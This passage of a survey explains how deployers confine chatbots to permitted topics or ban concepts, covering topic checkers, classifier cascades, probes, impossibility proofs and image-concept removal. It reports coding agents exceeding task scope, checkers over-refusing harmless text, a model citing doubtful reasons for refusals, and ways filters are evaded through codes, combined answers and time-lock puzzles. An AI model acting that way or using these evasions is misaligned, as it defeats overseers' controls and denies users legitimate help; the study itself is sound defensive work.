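| A permitted list | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| A revised permitted list | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| A forbidden list | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| A permitted and a forbidden list | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

The forbidden list did so badly on off-topic messages because it mostly described attacks, which don't include requests such as hotel bookings. Combining it with the permitted list caught a few more violations but more than doubled the over-restriction. Pal and colleagues found it more useful to make the permitted list's wording more precise, based on the messages the checker had misjudged. They report that in everyday use the system blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and allows less than 2% of those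 it should block.

The checker also blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a permitted request with something else, so a customer who asks the travel assistant for a hotel and a poem about Lisbon will probably get neither.

Results can be much better on invented requests than on real ones. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, had GPT-4o write pairs of system prompts and user requests, then trained a small classifier to recognise off-topic requests. On new pairs from the same source, its precision and recall were both 0.99. Many of these requests were obviously off-topic, such as asking a healthcare chatbot for a Python program.

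In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested topic checkers on 200 real requests to a JPMorgan chatbot for a cash-management product. Of these, 46 were off-topic. Their small trained model classified 76% correctly and GPT-5.2 72%, but approving every request would have scored 77%. The average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic requests is a fairer measure. By that measure, the trained model scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, while approving everything would score about 0.44. GPT-5.2 was therefore hardly better than no checker, at least with the prompt that another language model had written for it.

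The bank's customers probably ask about money even when they stray from the product, and closely related topics are hard to separate. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) met the same difficulty in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. Their method needs only on-topic examples. It records which sparse-autoencoder features tend to follow each other from layer to layer, then flags texts with unfamiliar sequences. With a small model, it did poorly on a dataset of requests sorted into 150 narrow types, because many of these types activate the same features.

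A check that takes less compute measures how similar a request is to permitted material. An assistant for railway engineers, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026), rejects a question if its average cosine similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3, and rejects its own answer if the similarity is below 0.5. Chua and colleagues used a similar method to compare requests with the system prompt and caught only 42% of off-topic requests.

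### Training a model for one job

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform some tasks and refuse all others. In one experiment, they trained Mistral 7B to accept language tasks, such as summarising and writing stories, and to refuse examples from maths and programming. They also tested it on other kinds of off-topic task.

| Method | Permitted tasks refused | Maths and programming refused | Other off-topic tasks refused |
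|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse maths and programming, but not everything else outside its job. This is a serious weakness because a permitted list is mainly meant to exclude requests that nobody foresaw. Fine-tuning worked much better when the examples of requests to refuse were more varied, and Yunis and colleagues recommend it in that case.

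The probe, which accepts or refuses requests based on the model's activations, generalised best here but also refused almost a fifth of permitted tasks. Circuit Breakers is a training method that keeps the model's activations close to their original values on permitted tasks and pushes them at right angles to their original values on other tasks. This disrupts the model's output on off-topic requests, so an administrator who wants a polite refusal has to add one separately.

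Training a model on examples close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests can reduce over-restriction. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains a model to refuse only the harmful part of a topic and tests it on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. Training with boundary examples cut refusals of harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of harmful ones also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The paper studies a ban rather than a permitted list, but similar examples could teach the dental assistant to discuss appointments without discussing treatment.

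### Putting a bound on off-topic answers

None of these methods guarantees anything about a request that nobody has tested. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a guarantee by adding a small guide model trained only on on-topic text. The main model proposes an answer y to a request x, and the program accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(k × N) × G(y)

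Here L is the probability of the answer under the main model, G is its probability under the guide, N is its length in tokens, and k sets how strict the test is. If the program rejects T proposals in a row, it gives no answer.

The inequality limits how likely the program is to output a particular text. The program rejects y if the main model's probability of writing it exceeds the right-hand side. Each attempt can therefore output y with at most that probability, and T attempts with at most T times that. G(y) is usually tiny for an off-topic text. The guide isn't given the request, so a user can't raise the limit by rewording the request.

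Confining a model to permitted topics also loses some good answers. On a set of medical questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when each off-topic text in a test collection had to have a probability below 1 in 100,000, and to 47.7% when the limit was 1 in 10 billion. The limit applies to each text separately, so the total probability of an off-topic answer can be much higher.

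### Only approved answers

The strictest form is a fixed set of approved outputs. The model only chooses among replies that people have written or read in advance, and a token mask can ensure that it produces nothing else, whatever a user types. A dental practice might manage with forty replies, plus blanks that a program fills with dates from the calendar.

But a nervous patient who asks whether a friend can sit in during treatment will be told to ring the practice, unless someone has written a reply to that question.

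Approval also covers only the text of a reply, so the model may still give an approved reply to the wrong question. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a terrible one to "How often should I shower?" Their guide model could accept it in both cases, and a fixed list would have the same problem. They suggest making answers more explicit. If the model answered the shower question with "You need to file a tax return once a year", the user could at least see that something had gone wrong.

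### Does a harmless answer show lost control?

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and that its other safeguards may fail too. They cite the Air Canada case, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. But the chatbot's mistake was about the airline's own bereavement fares, so a list of permitted topics would not have prevented it.

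A model that answers an off-topic request may simply be helping the user. A bank customer who gets a maths problem solved is no worse off, and Pal and colleagues note that some companies may choose to answer such requests. This explanation is most convincing when nobody has told the model its limits. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents made changes outside their task in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 cases. None of the agents did so when the researchers stated the limits explicitly.

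The system prompts in *OffTopicEval* stated the limits, so the models failed to follow an instruction even if their answers were harmless. OpenAI (2025) expects its models to obey developers except in specific cases, such as when an instruction would cause harm. A correct off-topic answer can also create regulatory problems for the administrator. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only explain how to use a clinical research platform. If it recommends a treatment, it may breach regulations even if the advice is right.

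It is less clear that such failures predict dangerous ones. Given only a general description of the assistant, Uber's checker caught far more of the attacks than of the off-topic messages, so a model can recognise one well and the other poorly. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most direct questions but refused most disguised ones. If it had been unable to tell what was off-topic, the disguised questions should have been harder to catch. It may have treated a plain exam question as harmless and the disguise as suspicious.

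Llama 3.3's behaviour after its first mistake fits the idea of lost control better, because one disguised question weakened the restriction for later questions. But those were harmless exam questions too, so an administrator who wants to know whether an assistant would give dangerous advice has to test that separately.

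## Can a separate checker recognise every expression of a concept?

Uber uses a checker to determine whether a request belongs to an assistant's job. An administrator can enforce a ban on a concept in the same way, using a separate model to check whether a text expresses a banned concept such as wine. This requires no access to the chatbot's logits or weights, so it also works with a rented closed model. The ban's accuracy depends on the checker, which may miss some descriptions of wine and flag harmless text.

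### Before, during or after the answer

Checking the request is fastest because it can stop the chatbot before it writes anything, but it can't catch wine that the model adds to a Roman banquet unasked. Checking the finished answer can catch it, but the user has to wait for the whole answer and then for the check. If the program shows the answer immediately and checks it afterwards, the user may read the passage about wine before the program removes it.

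Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so companies check it in pieces. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software checks every 200 tokens by default. Larger pieces mean fewer checks, but the user either waits longer for the first words or reads more unchecked text. On a current graphics processor, a short verdict from a model with 1.7 billion parameters took 27 milliseconds, and four checks on a long answer took 107 milliseconds in total. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a faster chip for this job, but even by their figures most users would hardly notice the current delay. Larger checkers that reason before they answer take much longer.

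Some answers express a concept only when read together with the request. "Yes, the older one goes better with lamb" is about wine if the user asked about two bottles of Burgundy, and about cheese if the user asked about two cheeses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed this by replacing two classifiers, one for requests and one that checked answers in isolation, with an exchange classifier. This classifier checks the request and then, as the model writes the answer, checks the two together.

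### Judging a sentence before it ends

A checker that reads unfinished answers is hard to train because the training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two training texts begin "She raised a glass of", and the one that continues with "merlot" is labelled 1 for wine while the one that continues with "water" is labelled 0. Ordinary training pushes the checker towards a probability of 50% on the shared opening, although the opening doesn't yet express wine.

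Cunningham and colleagues faced this problem with a linear probe that reads Claude's own activations at every token. They average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag. Then they weight the training loss at each position t by the averaged score z:

weight at t = exp(z at t ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z ÷ τ) over all positions

With τ = 1, a position with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of a position with a score of −3. The opening therefore has little effect on training, which mostly adjusts the scores around "merlot". In a text that doesn't refer to wine, the same formula gives the most weight to any position with a wrongly high score. This is useful because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

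### Fixed categories or a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how engineers build a traditional safety classifier. They write a policy, label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe, and train the classifier on the labelled texts. The classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the examples. If an administrator later decides to allow cooking wine, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. Existing classifiers cover widely shared concerns such as violence and self-harm.

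Anthropic saves some of this work by writing a "constitution" that lists what is and isn't allowed, and having a language model generate the training examples from it. A new concept still requires a new round of training.

A checker that reads a written policy does not need retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. To ban wine, an administrator writes a paragraph that describes the ban and explains how to treat borderline cases such as communion wine, and can revise it the same day.

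Checkers that work from a written policy are less accurate on some tasks and need more computation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models judged each text under several policies at once and scored only if every verdict was right. The larger safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for one of OpenAI's internal checkers. The larger safeguard model's F1 scores on two public collections of moderated text were 82.9% and 79.3%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better, but few administrators have that many for an unusual concept.

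### How well do checkers apply a new policy?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 1,000 invented conversations, each with policies written for it. The easiest kind of policy has about 16 independent rules, of which the conversation breaks five or six. A harder version adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest version expresses everything through made-up concepts, which a model can't have learned about in training. The table shows how often a checker named exactly the rules the conversation broke.

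| Checker | Independent rules | With exceptions | With made-up concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all rules at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, all rules at once | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, all rules at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

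These scores understate how accurate a checker would be for an administrator with a single ban. If a checker judges each of 16 rules correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 right with probability p¹⁶. GPT-5.5's score of 54.0% gives a p of about 0.96, so it probably judged about 96% of the individual rules correctly.

An administrator with a long policy and a small checker should have the checker judge one rule at a time. Doing this raised the safeguard model's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. Part of this gain came from the way the researchers had already put the relevant exceptions next to each rule. The method also needs a separate run for every rule.

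A common mistake was to match keywords without checking who had made a claim or whether the speaker had denied it. A checker that does this might flag "I can't recommend a wine" as a recommendation. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the conversations when it received all the rules at once. Zhang and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores, but an administrator has to decide what to do with an answer when the checker gives no verdict.

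Some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the labels. Language models wrote the policies and labelled each conversation by voting on which rules it broke. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed.

### What is a flag worth?

A checker with low error rates can still raise many false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers express wine, and the checker catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 4% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers:

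- 50 express wine, and the checker flags 45 of them.
- 950 don't express wine, and the checker flags 38 of them.

The checker flags 83 answers, or 8.3%, and only 45 of those flags (about 54%) are correct. It passes the other 917 answers, of which 5 express wine. Blocking the flagged answers therefore cuts the violation rate among the answers users see from 5% to about 0.5%, but it also blocks 38 harmless answers.

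In general, if v is the share of answers that violate the ban, r the share of violations that the checker catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = r × v ÷ [r × v + f × (1 − v)]

The same checker gives very different results depending on v:

| Answers that violate | Answers flagged | Flags that are right | Violations among answers that pass |
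|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 96% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 54% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 2% | 0.01% |

The checker's flags are less reliable when violations are rare. If half the texts in a test set are violations, 96% of its flags are right, but on a homework chatbot where one answer in a thousand mentions wine, 98% would be wrong. To make 90% of the flags right when 5% of answers violate the ban, the administrator would have to reduce f, the share of permitted answers wrongly flagged, from 4% to about 0.5% without missing more violations.

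An administrator should therefore measure v before deciding how to handle flagged answers. If most flags are wrong, refusing every flagged answer is excessive. The program could instead ask the chatbot for another answer, which loses little if the original was harmless.

### A cheap check on everything, a careful check on a few

Sending flagged answers to a second checker can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the second checker judges each of the 83 flagged answers correctly 90% of the time. It would confirm about 40 of the 45 real violations and only 4 of the 38 false alarms, so about 91% of the remaining flags would be right. But the two checkers together would catch only 81% of all violations, because both would have to flag an answer.

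This calculation assumes that the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, but two models trained in the same way may misread the same sentence. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

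Checking in two steps also saves money. Anthropic uses the method to keep Claude from giving information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. To test each version, people tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Anthropic's system | Computing cost | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic flagged |
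|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Most of the last drop in compute comes from replacing the small classifier with a probe. The small classifier uses a third as much compute as the larger one and reads everything, while the larger one reads about 10% of the traffic. Together they use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything. The probe adds almost no compute, because Claude has already computed the activations, and it passes on only 5.5% of the traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of 0.43. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the compute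 needed to run the model in early 2025, and the company now puts the figure at roughly 1%.

The evidence that the probe-based system is also the safest is weak. At the previous system's failure rate, we would expect about 1.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. With a flag rate of 0.05%, the system seldom interferes with ordinary users, but we can't tell from that rate how many of the flags were correct.

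*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, which screens for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and the system consults the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash when the score falls in between. Consulting Flash on 8% of requests produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. One combination of the two did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

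Long inputs were a particular problem, partly because averaging a probe's scores over a whole text can hide a short passage about the concept. Suppose a probe gives a score of 5 to each of ten consecutive tokens about wine and −1 to every other token. The average is 2 in a text of 20 tokens, but −0.94 in a text of 1,000. Kramár and colleagues instead use the highest score, or the highest average over a short stretch such as ten tokens, which would be 5 in both texts. However, a longer text has more stretches that could score high by accident. They also warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the checker.

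OpenAI uses small classifiers to find content about biology or self-harm, then has a reasoning model check it against a detailed policy. It also uses the reasoning model on generated images. In some recent launches, this reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. An administrator who wants to restrict wine could use the same design, sending anything about food, drink or parties to a checker that applies a written policy and letting everything else through.

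### Harmless text that checkers block

Over-restriction is worst in text that is close to the forbidden concept. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's original system, tested it on harmless chemistry questions from two exam collections. The system wrongly flagged 1.50% of those from MMLU, a general collection, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry. A checker for wine would probably make similar mistakes on texts about vinegar, fermentation or the Last Supper.

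Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, measured over-restriction across a much wider range of subjects. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet, and matched them all to 3,121 Wikipedia articles. Every two weeks, a program gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot the text of each article and asked them to repeat it, so that a refusal could not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Once a week, the program also sent the articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier with fixed categories.

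| System | All articles refused or flagged | Articles on topics censored in China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

The endpoint is the clearest example of a separate checker here. DeepSeek often returned an error code instead of a written refusal, so it may use a separate filter too.

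Violence accounted for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags. The flagged articles included one that described the car accident in which Joe Biden's first wife and daughter died, some on human rights in Turkmenistan, and many on police dramas. OpenAI's description of the endpoint exempts neutral depictions of violence in context, which is how an encyclopedia normally covers it. If none of the articles breaks OpenAI's rules, the 2.4% is a false-alarm rate, the f in the formula above. The rate for ordinary chatbot answers could well be lower, since a whole Wikipedia article has many more sentences that could trigger a flag, and the researchers chose controversial subjects.

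GPT-4.1's 3.9% is weaker evidence about restricted topics, because 69.8% of its refusals cited the length of the text. That explanation is doubtful, since the model refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs because of its length but repeated a longer article in more than 380 cases.

The results also changed without announcement. GPT-5 had refused none of the articles on abortion, but in early September 2025 it refused 20% of them, citing medical instructions and dosages. When refusals by GPT-4.1 also rose, Dai and colleagues ran some of its requests 100 times. It never refused an article on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that article in the regular test. An administrator who relies on another company's model or checker should therefore regularly rerun a fixed set of borderline texts, several times each.

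### The argument that perfect checking is impossible

Better training and larger models should reduce both kinds of error, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that no checker can completely enforce a restriction on meaning. Their impossibility results don't apply to string matching, which a program can do without error.

One of their arguments concerns programs, which language models often write. Suppose a company wants to block any program that would print the word "wine" when run. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program. For any program Q, we can build a new program that runs Q silently and then prints "wine". The new program prints the word if and only if Q stops. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

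Their other main argument covers ordinary text of limited length. It has three premises:

1. Recoding a text doesn't remove its meaning for a reader who can reverse the recoding. If a sentence about wine is forbidden, the same sentence in a secret code is forbidden too when the reader knows the code.
2. The model can apply any reversible recoding that a user describes.
3. The user may know any recoding at all, and the checker can't find out which.

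Suppose the checker forbids "They drank a bottle of wine" and permits "The train leaves at nine". Some reversible recoding turns the first sentence into the second, as when two people agree on a code phrase. The model could have applied this recoding (premise 2), and the user may be able to reverse it (premise 3). The sentence about the train might then mean wine to this user, so the checker must forbid it too (premise 1). The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so a consistent checker must forbid either everything or nothing.

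Glukhov and colleagues add that someone can combine permitted outputs to obtain forbidden information. A company's chatbot might say in one conversation that the board meets on Friday, in another that a rival's directors are in town that day, and in a third that the press office has cancelled all leave. None of these answers reveals a merger, but someone who collects all three may guess it. A checker that reads one conversation at a time can't prevent this. The problem even affects string-based rules and lists of approved outputs, because a choice between two replies can convey the answer to a yes-or-no question.

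### Do the premises hold?

The recoding argument depends heavily on treating what a user may know as if the user knew it. A patient at the alcohol clinic who reads that the train leaves at nine will think of a train. If the definition of a violation includes the actual audience, as in C(x, c, h), the sentence is permitted for practically everyone except a user who has set up the code to get around the ban. This exception matters a great deal to a company guarding a secret, but much less to a clinic that doesn't want to make its patients think of wine.

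In 2023, models could not apply every recoding, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The premise that they can is more plausible now, but disguising a text can still make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise that attackers had used, and to 32.3% with another.

The theorem also doesn't cover many current checkers. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result doesn't apply to checkers that consider requests and answers together, as exchange classifiers do, and that they didn't examine methods that use a model's internal representations, as probes do. If the user has to explain a code in the conversation, an exchange classifier can read the explanation too, so it may recognise the disguise.

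Rice's theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, while real computers and model outputs are finite. It also rules out only a checker that is right about every program, and many programs are easy to judge. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the practical problem is hard. The theorem has little relevance for an administrator who restricts stories or medical advice, because those texts aren't programs.

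Even when all the premises hold, the results cover only the worst case. They imply that some violation can always get through, but not how often this happens. The hypothetical checker that reduced the share of answers involving wine from 5% to 0.5% is imperfect in the theorem's sense, but the clinic may still be happy with it. The argument about pieces is harder to dismiss, because a user can get around the checker without a secret code, by asking several questions and combining the answers.

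### Puzzles that a filter has no time to solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the more realistic premise that a filter has to be much faster than the model it protects. This is normally true, since a company wouldn't want to pay for two equally large models.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a well-known version, the solver has to square a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Take n = 77, start with 2 and square ten times:

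2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. The maker can replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16, the same answer that the squarings give. When n has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to factor it, so everyone else has to do all the squarings one after another.

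A puzzle like this can hide a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. A harmless prompt can be worded in many equally natural ways, and the choice of wording can encode the puzzle. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a fast filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, provided that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. They also prove a version of this result for filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it.

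The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that ordinary models behave this way. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and carries out what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that it may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses which once seemed contrived have led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a prompt filter alone when the model itself may be untrustworthy, but it gives a clinic with an ordinary chatbot little reason to worry. It also assumes that the filter cannot access the model's internals. A probe can, so it could in principle detect the request after the model has unlocked it.

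In Ball and colleagues' theorem about outputs, the filter fails even when it is allowed more time than the model, because the harm is hidden behind a puzzle and nobody can recognise it in a reasonable time. They note that filtering outputs is trivial if harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem hardly affects a ban on wine, where the test is whether an ordinary reader would think of wine. It is more relevant to concepts such as discrimination. In their example, an AI writes a complex business plan that saves money by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. A checker could read the whole plan without finding out which clients it excludes.

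## How do language models keep a forbidden concept out of a generated image?

A request for a picture often passes through a language model before it reaches the image generator. ChatGPT began to work this way in 2023, when OpenAI added an image generator to it as a component, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes. The language model turns a short request into a fuller prompt, and the generator draws what the prompt describes. An administrator who forbids wine can therefore act at four points:

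| Where the restriction acts | What happens to a request for a Roman banquet |
|---|---|
| The user's request | A checker refuses it if it asks for wine |
| The prompt | The language model writes "goblets of pomegranate juice" |
| The drawing steps | The program pushes the picture away from wine as it removes noise |
| The finished picture | A checker looks for wine, then blocks the picture or has it edited |

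The language model can also introduce the forbidden concept. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an open image system, calls a prompt rewriter essential because users' requests leave out much of the detail a generator needs. But it warns that many rewriters write too much and invent details that drift from the user's intent. If wine is forbidden, a rewriter that embellishes "a Roman banquet" may well add it.

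### Microsoft's founder in a bar

In 2023, Ni and colleagues at Microsoft believed they were the first to study image generation in which an administrator can forbid any concept. They called the task "open-vocabulary responsible visual synthesis" (ORES). Earlier filters covered fixed categories such as nudity. In ORES, the image must leave out the forbidden concept but otherwise stay as close as possible to what the user would have received without the restriction.

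In their main example, the user asks for "Microsoft's founder is drinking wine in a bar" and the administrator has forbidden "Bill Gates". The picture should keep the bar, the wine and somebody drinking it, but the drinker must not be Gates. Ni and colleagues use ChatGPT to rewrite the request and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to draw it:

1. The researchers write 16 training examples. Each contains a request, a forbidden concept and three acceptable rewrites.
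2. ChatGPT expands a short description of the task into a full instruction for rewriting requests.
3. ChatGPT follows this instruction on a batch of examples. It then receives its own rewrites, the acceptable ones and the earlier versions of the instruction, and revises the instruction. It goes through the examples twice.
4. When a user makes a request, ChatGPT rewrites it according to the final instruction. The request about Microsoft's founder could become "A man is drinking wine in a bar".
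5. The diffusion model draws the picture in 20 steps. It follows the original request for the first 2 steps and the rewritten prompt for the other 18.

The researchers run the first three steps only once, because the finished instruction works with any forbidden concept. If x is the noisy picture and f is one step of noise removal, the last step of the method is

next x = f(x, original request) for steps 1 and 2

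next x = f(x, rewritten prompt) for steps 3 to 20

The first steps can use the original request, even though it contains the forbidden concept, because they mostly settle the composition, such as where the bar and the drinker go. Details like a face emerge later. Ni and colleagues found that the picture resembled the original request more closely when more of the early steps used it. The method might work less well for a concept that is itself a large shape. If the administrator has forbidden arches, two steps could be enough to fix the outline of an arched bridge.

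They tested the method on their 100 pairs of requests and forbidden concepts, with five pictures per pair. One competing method deleted the forbidden words from the request, and another gave the forbidden concept to the generator as a negative prompt. They used both human volunteers and BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, to judge whether the concept was absent. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1.

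| Method | Concept absent: BLIP-2 | Concept absent: people | Similarity: pixels | Similarity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.504 | 0.494 |
| Negative prompt | 39.8% | 50.2% | 0.555 | 0.545 |
| Full method | 85.6% | 89.5% | 0.593 | 0.594 |
| Without the learned instruction | 28.8% | 30.3% | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| Rewritten prompt for all 20 steps | 84.7% | 88.0% | 0.507 | 0.431 |

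Following the original request for two steps hardly changed how often the concept was avoided, but it kept the picture much closer to what the user wanted. Avoidance depended on the instruction given to ChatGPT. When the researchers gave it the 16 examples and no instruction, it avoided the concept in only 28.8% of pictures. With an instruction written by people, it did so in 61.1%.

Most of the benefit came before any learning. ChatGPT's first draft of the instruction, written without the examples, reached 82.4%. One pass through the examples raised this to 83.3% and a second to 85.6%, but a third lowered it to 79.2%. These differences are small for a test with 100 cases, and two passes seems to have been chosen using the same test, so some of the improvement may be luck. When ChatGPT couldn't see the earlier versions of its instruction, revision made the result far worse than the first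 draft, at 31.5%.

### How much does 85.6% tell an administrator?

Most of the requests never named the forbidden concept, which gave rewriting an advantage over word lists. Many of the published examples also forbid a visual property, such as "frosted", "arched" or "neon green", so they are weaker evidence about a ban on wine, which can appear as a bottle, a stain or a vineyard.

BLIP-2, a 2023 model, answered questions like "Is there any golden brown in the image?" and could easily get them wrong. The volunteers ranked the three main methods in the same order as BLIP-2 did, so the ranking is fairly reliable. They disagreed with BLIP-2 most about negative prompts, by about 10 percentage points, possibly because negative prompts often left a faint trace of the concept that the volunteers were more willing to overlook.

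The similarity scores are harder to interpret. The automatic score compares the two pictures pixel by pixel, so moving the whole scene slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel, while replacing wine with grape juice changes very few. Ni and colleagues also gave a picture a similarity of 0.5 whenever it failed to avoid the concept. If r is the share of pictures that avoided it and s is their average similarity, then

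reported similarity = r × s + (1 − r) × 0.5

Solving for s gives 0.61 for the full method and 0.64 for negative prompts. So when a negative prompt worked, its picture was at least as close to the original in pixels as the full method's. The full method got a higher overall score because it succeeded more often. The same calculation with the volunteers' scores gives 0.61 and 0.59, so neither method has a clear advantage in preserving the rest of the picture.

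Rewriting can also change far more than the ban requires. ChatGPT's instructions were to replace the forbidden concept with "the opposite one". When "arched" was forbidden, it turned a curved bridge over a tranquil river into a straight bridge over a tumultuous river, even though the user had asked for a tranquil river and the administrator had not forbidden one. Many concepts, such as wine and Bill Gates, also have no opposite. It would be better to instruct ChatGPT to make the smallest change that removes the concept. The method sometimes did this, for example when it drew an ordinary person surfing instead of Darth Vader.

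### Subtracting a concept from a picture

A negative prompt acts on the drawing steps by changing classifier-free guidance, which normally contrasts the noise estimate for the prompt with one for an empty prompt. The standard rule, as *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) describes it, puts the unwanted concept in place of the empty prompt:

combined estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with the prompt − w × estimate with the negative prompt

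The same rule can be rearranged to show the push:

combined estimate = estimate with the prompt + w × (estimate with the prompt − estimate with the negative prompt)

At every step, the program exaggerates the difference between a dinner party and wine. The strength, w, was 12 in Ni and colleagues' test.

This is the image counterpart of subtracting a concept's logits. A noise estimate indicates how to change the pixels to make the picture more likely under a given prompt. In mathematical terms, it is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, with a minus sign. Adding and subtracting logarithms multiplies and divides the probabilities themselves, so the rule roughly aims for

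new score of picture x = p(x | prompt)^(1 + w) ÷ p(x | negative prompt)^w

A language model's logits are also log-probabilities, apart from a constant. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies guidance and negative prompts to language models, and the rule has the same form:

new logit = (1 + w) × logit with the prompt − w × logit with the negative prompt

In an invented example, only two tokens can follow "She raised a glass of", and w is 1:

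| Token | Logit with the prompt | Logit with the negative prompt "wine" | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " merlot" | 3 | 5 | 1 | 73% | 12% |
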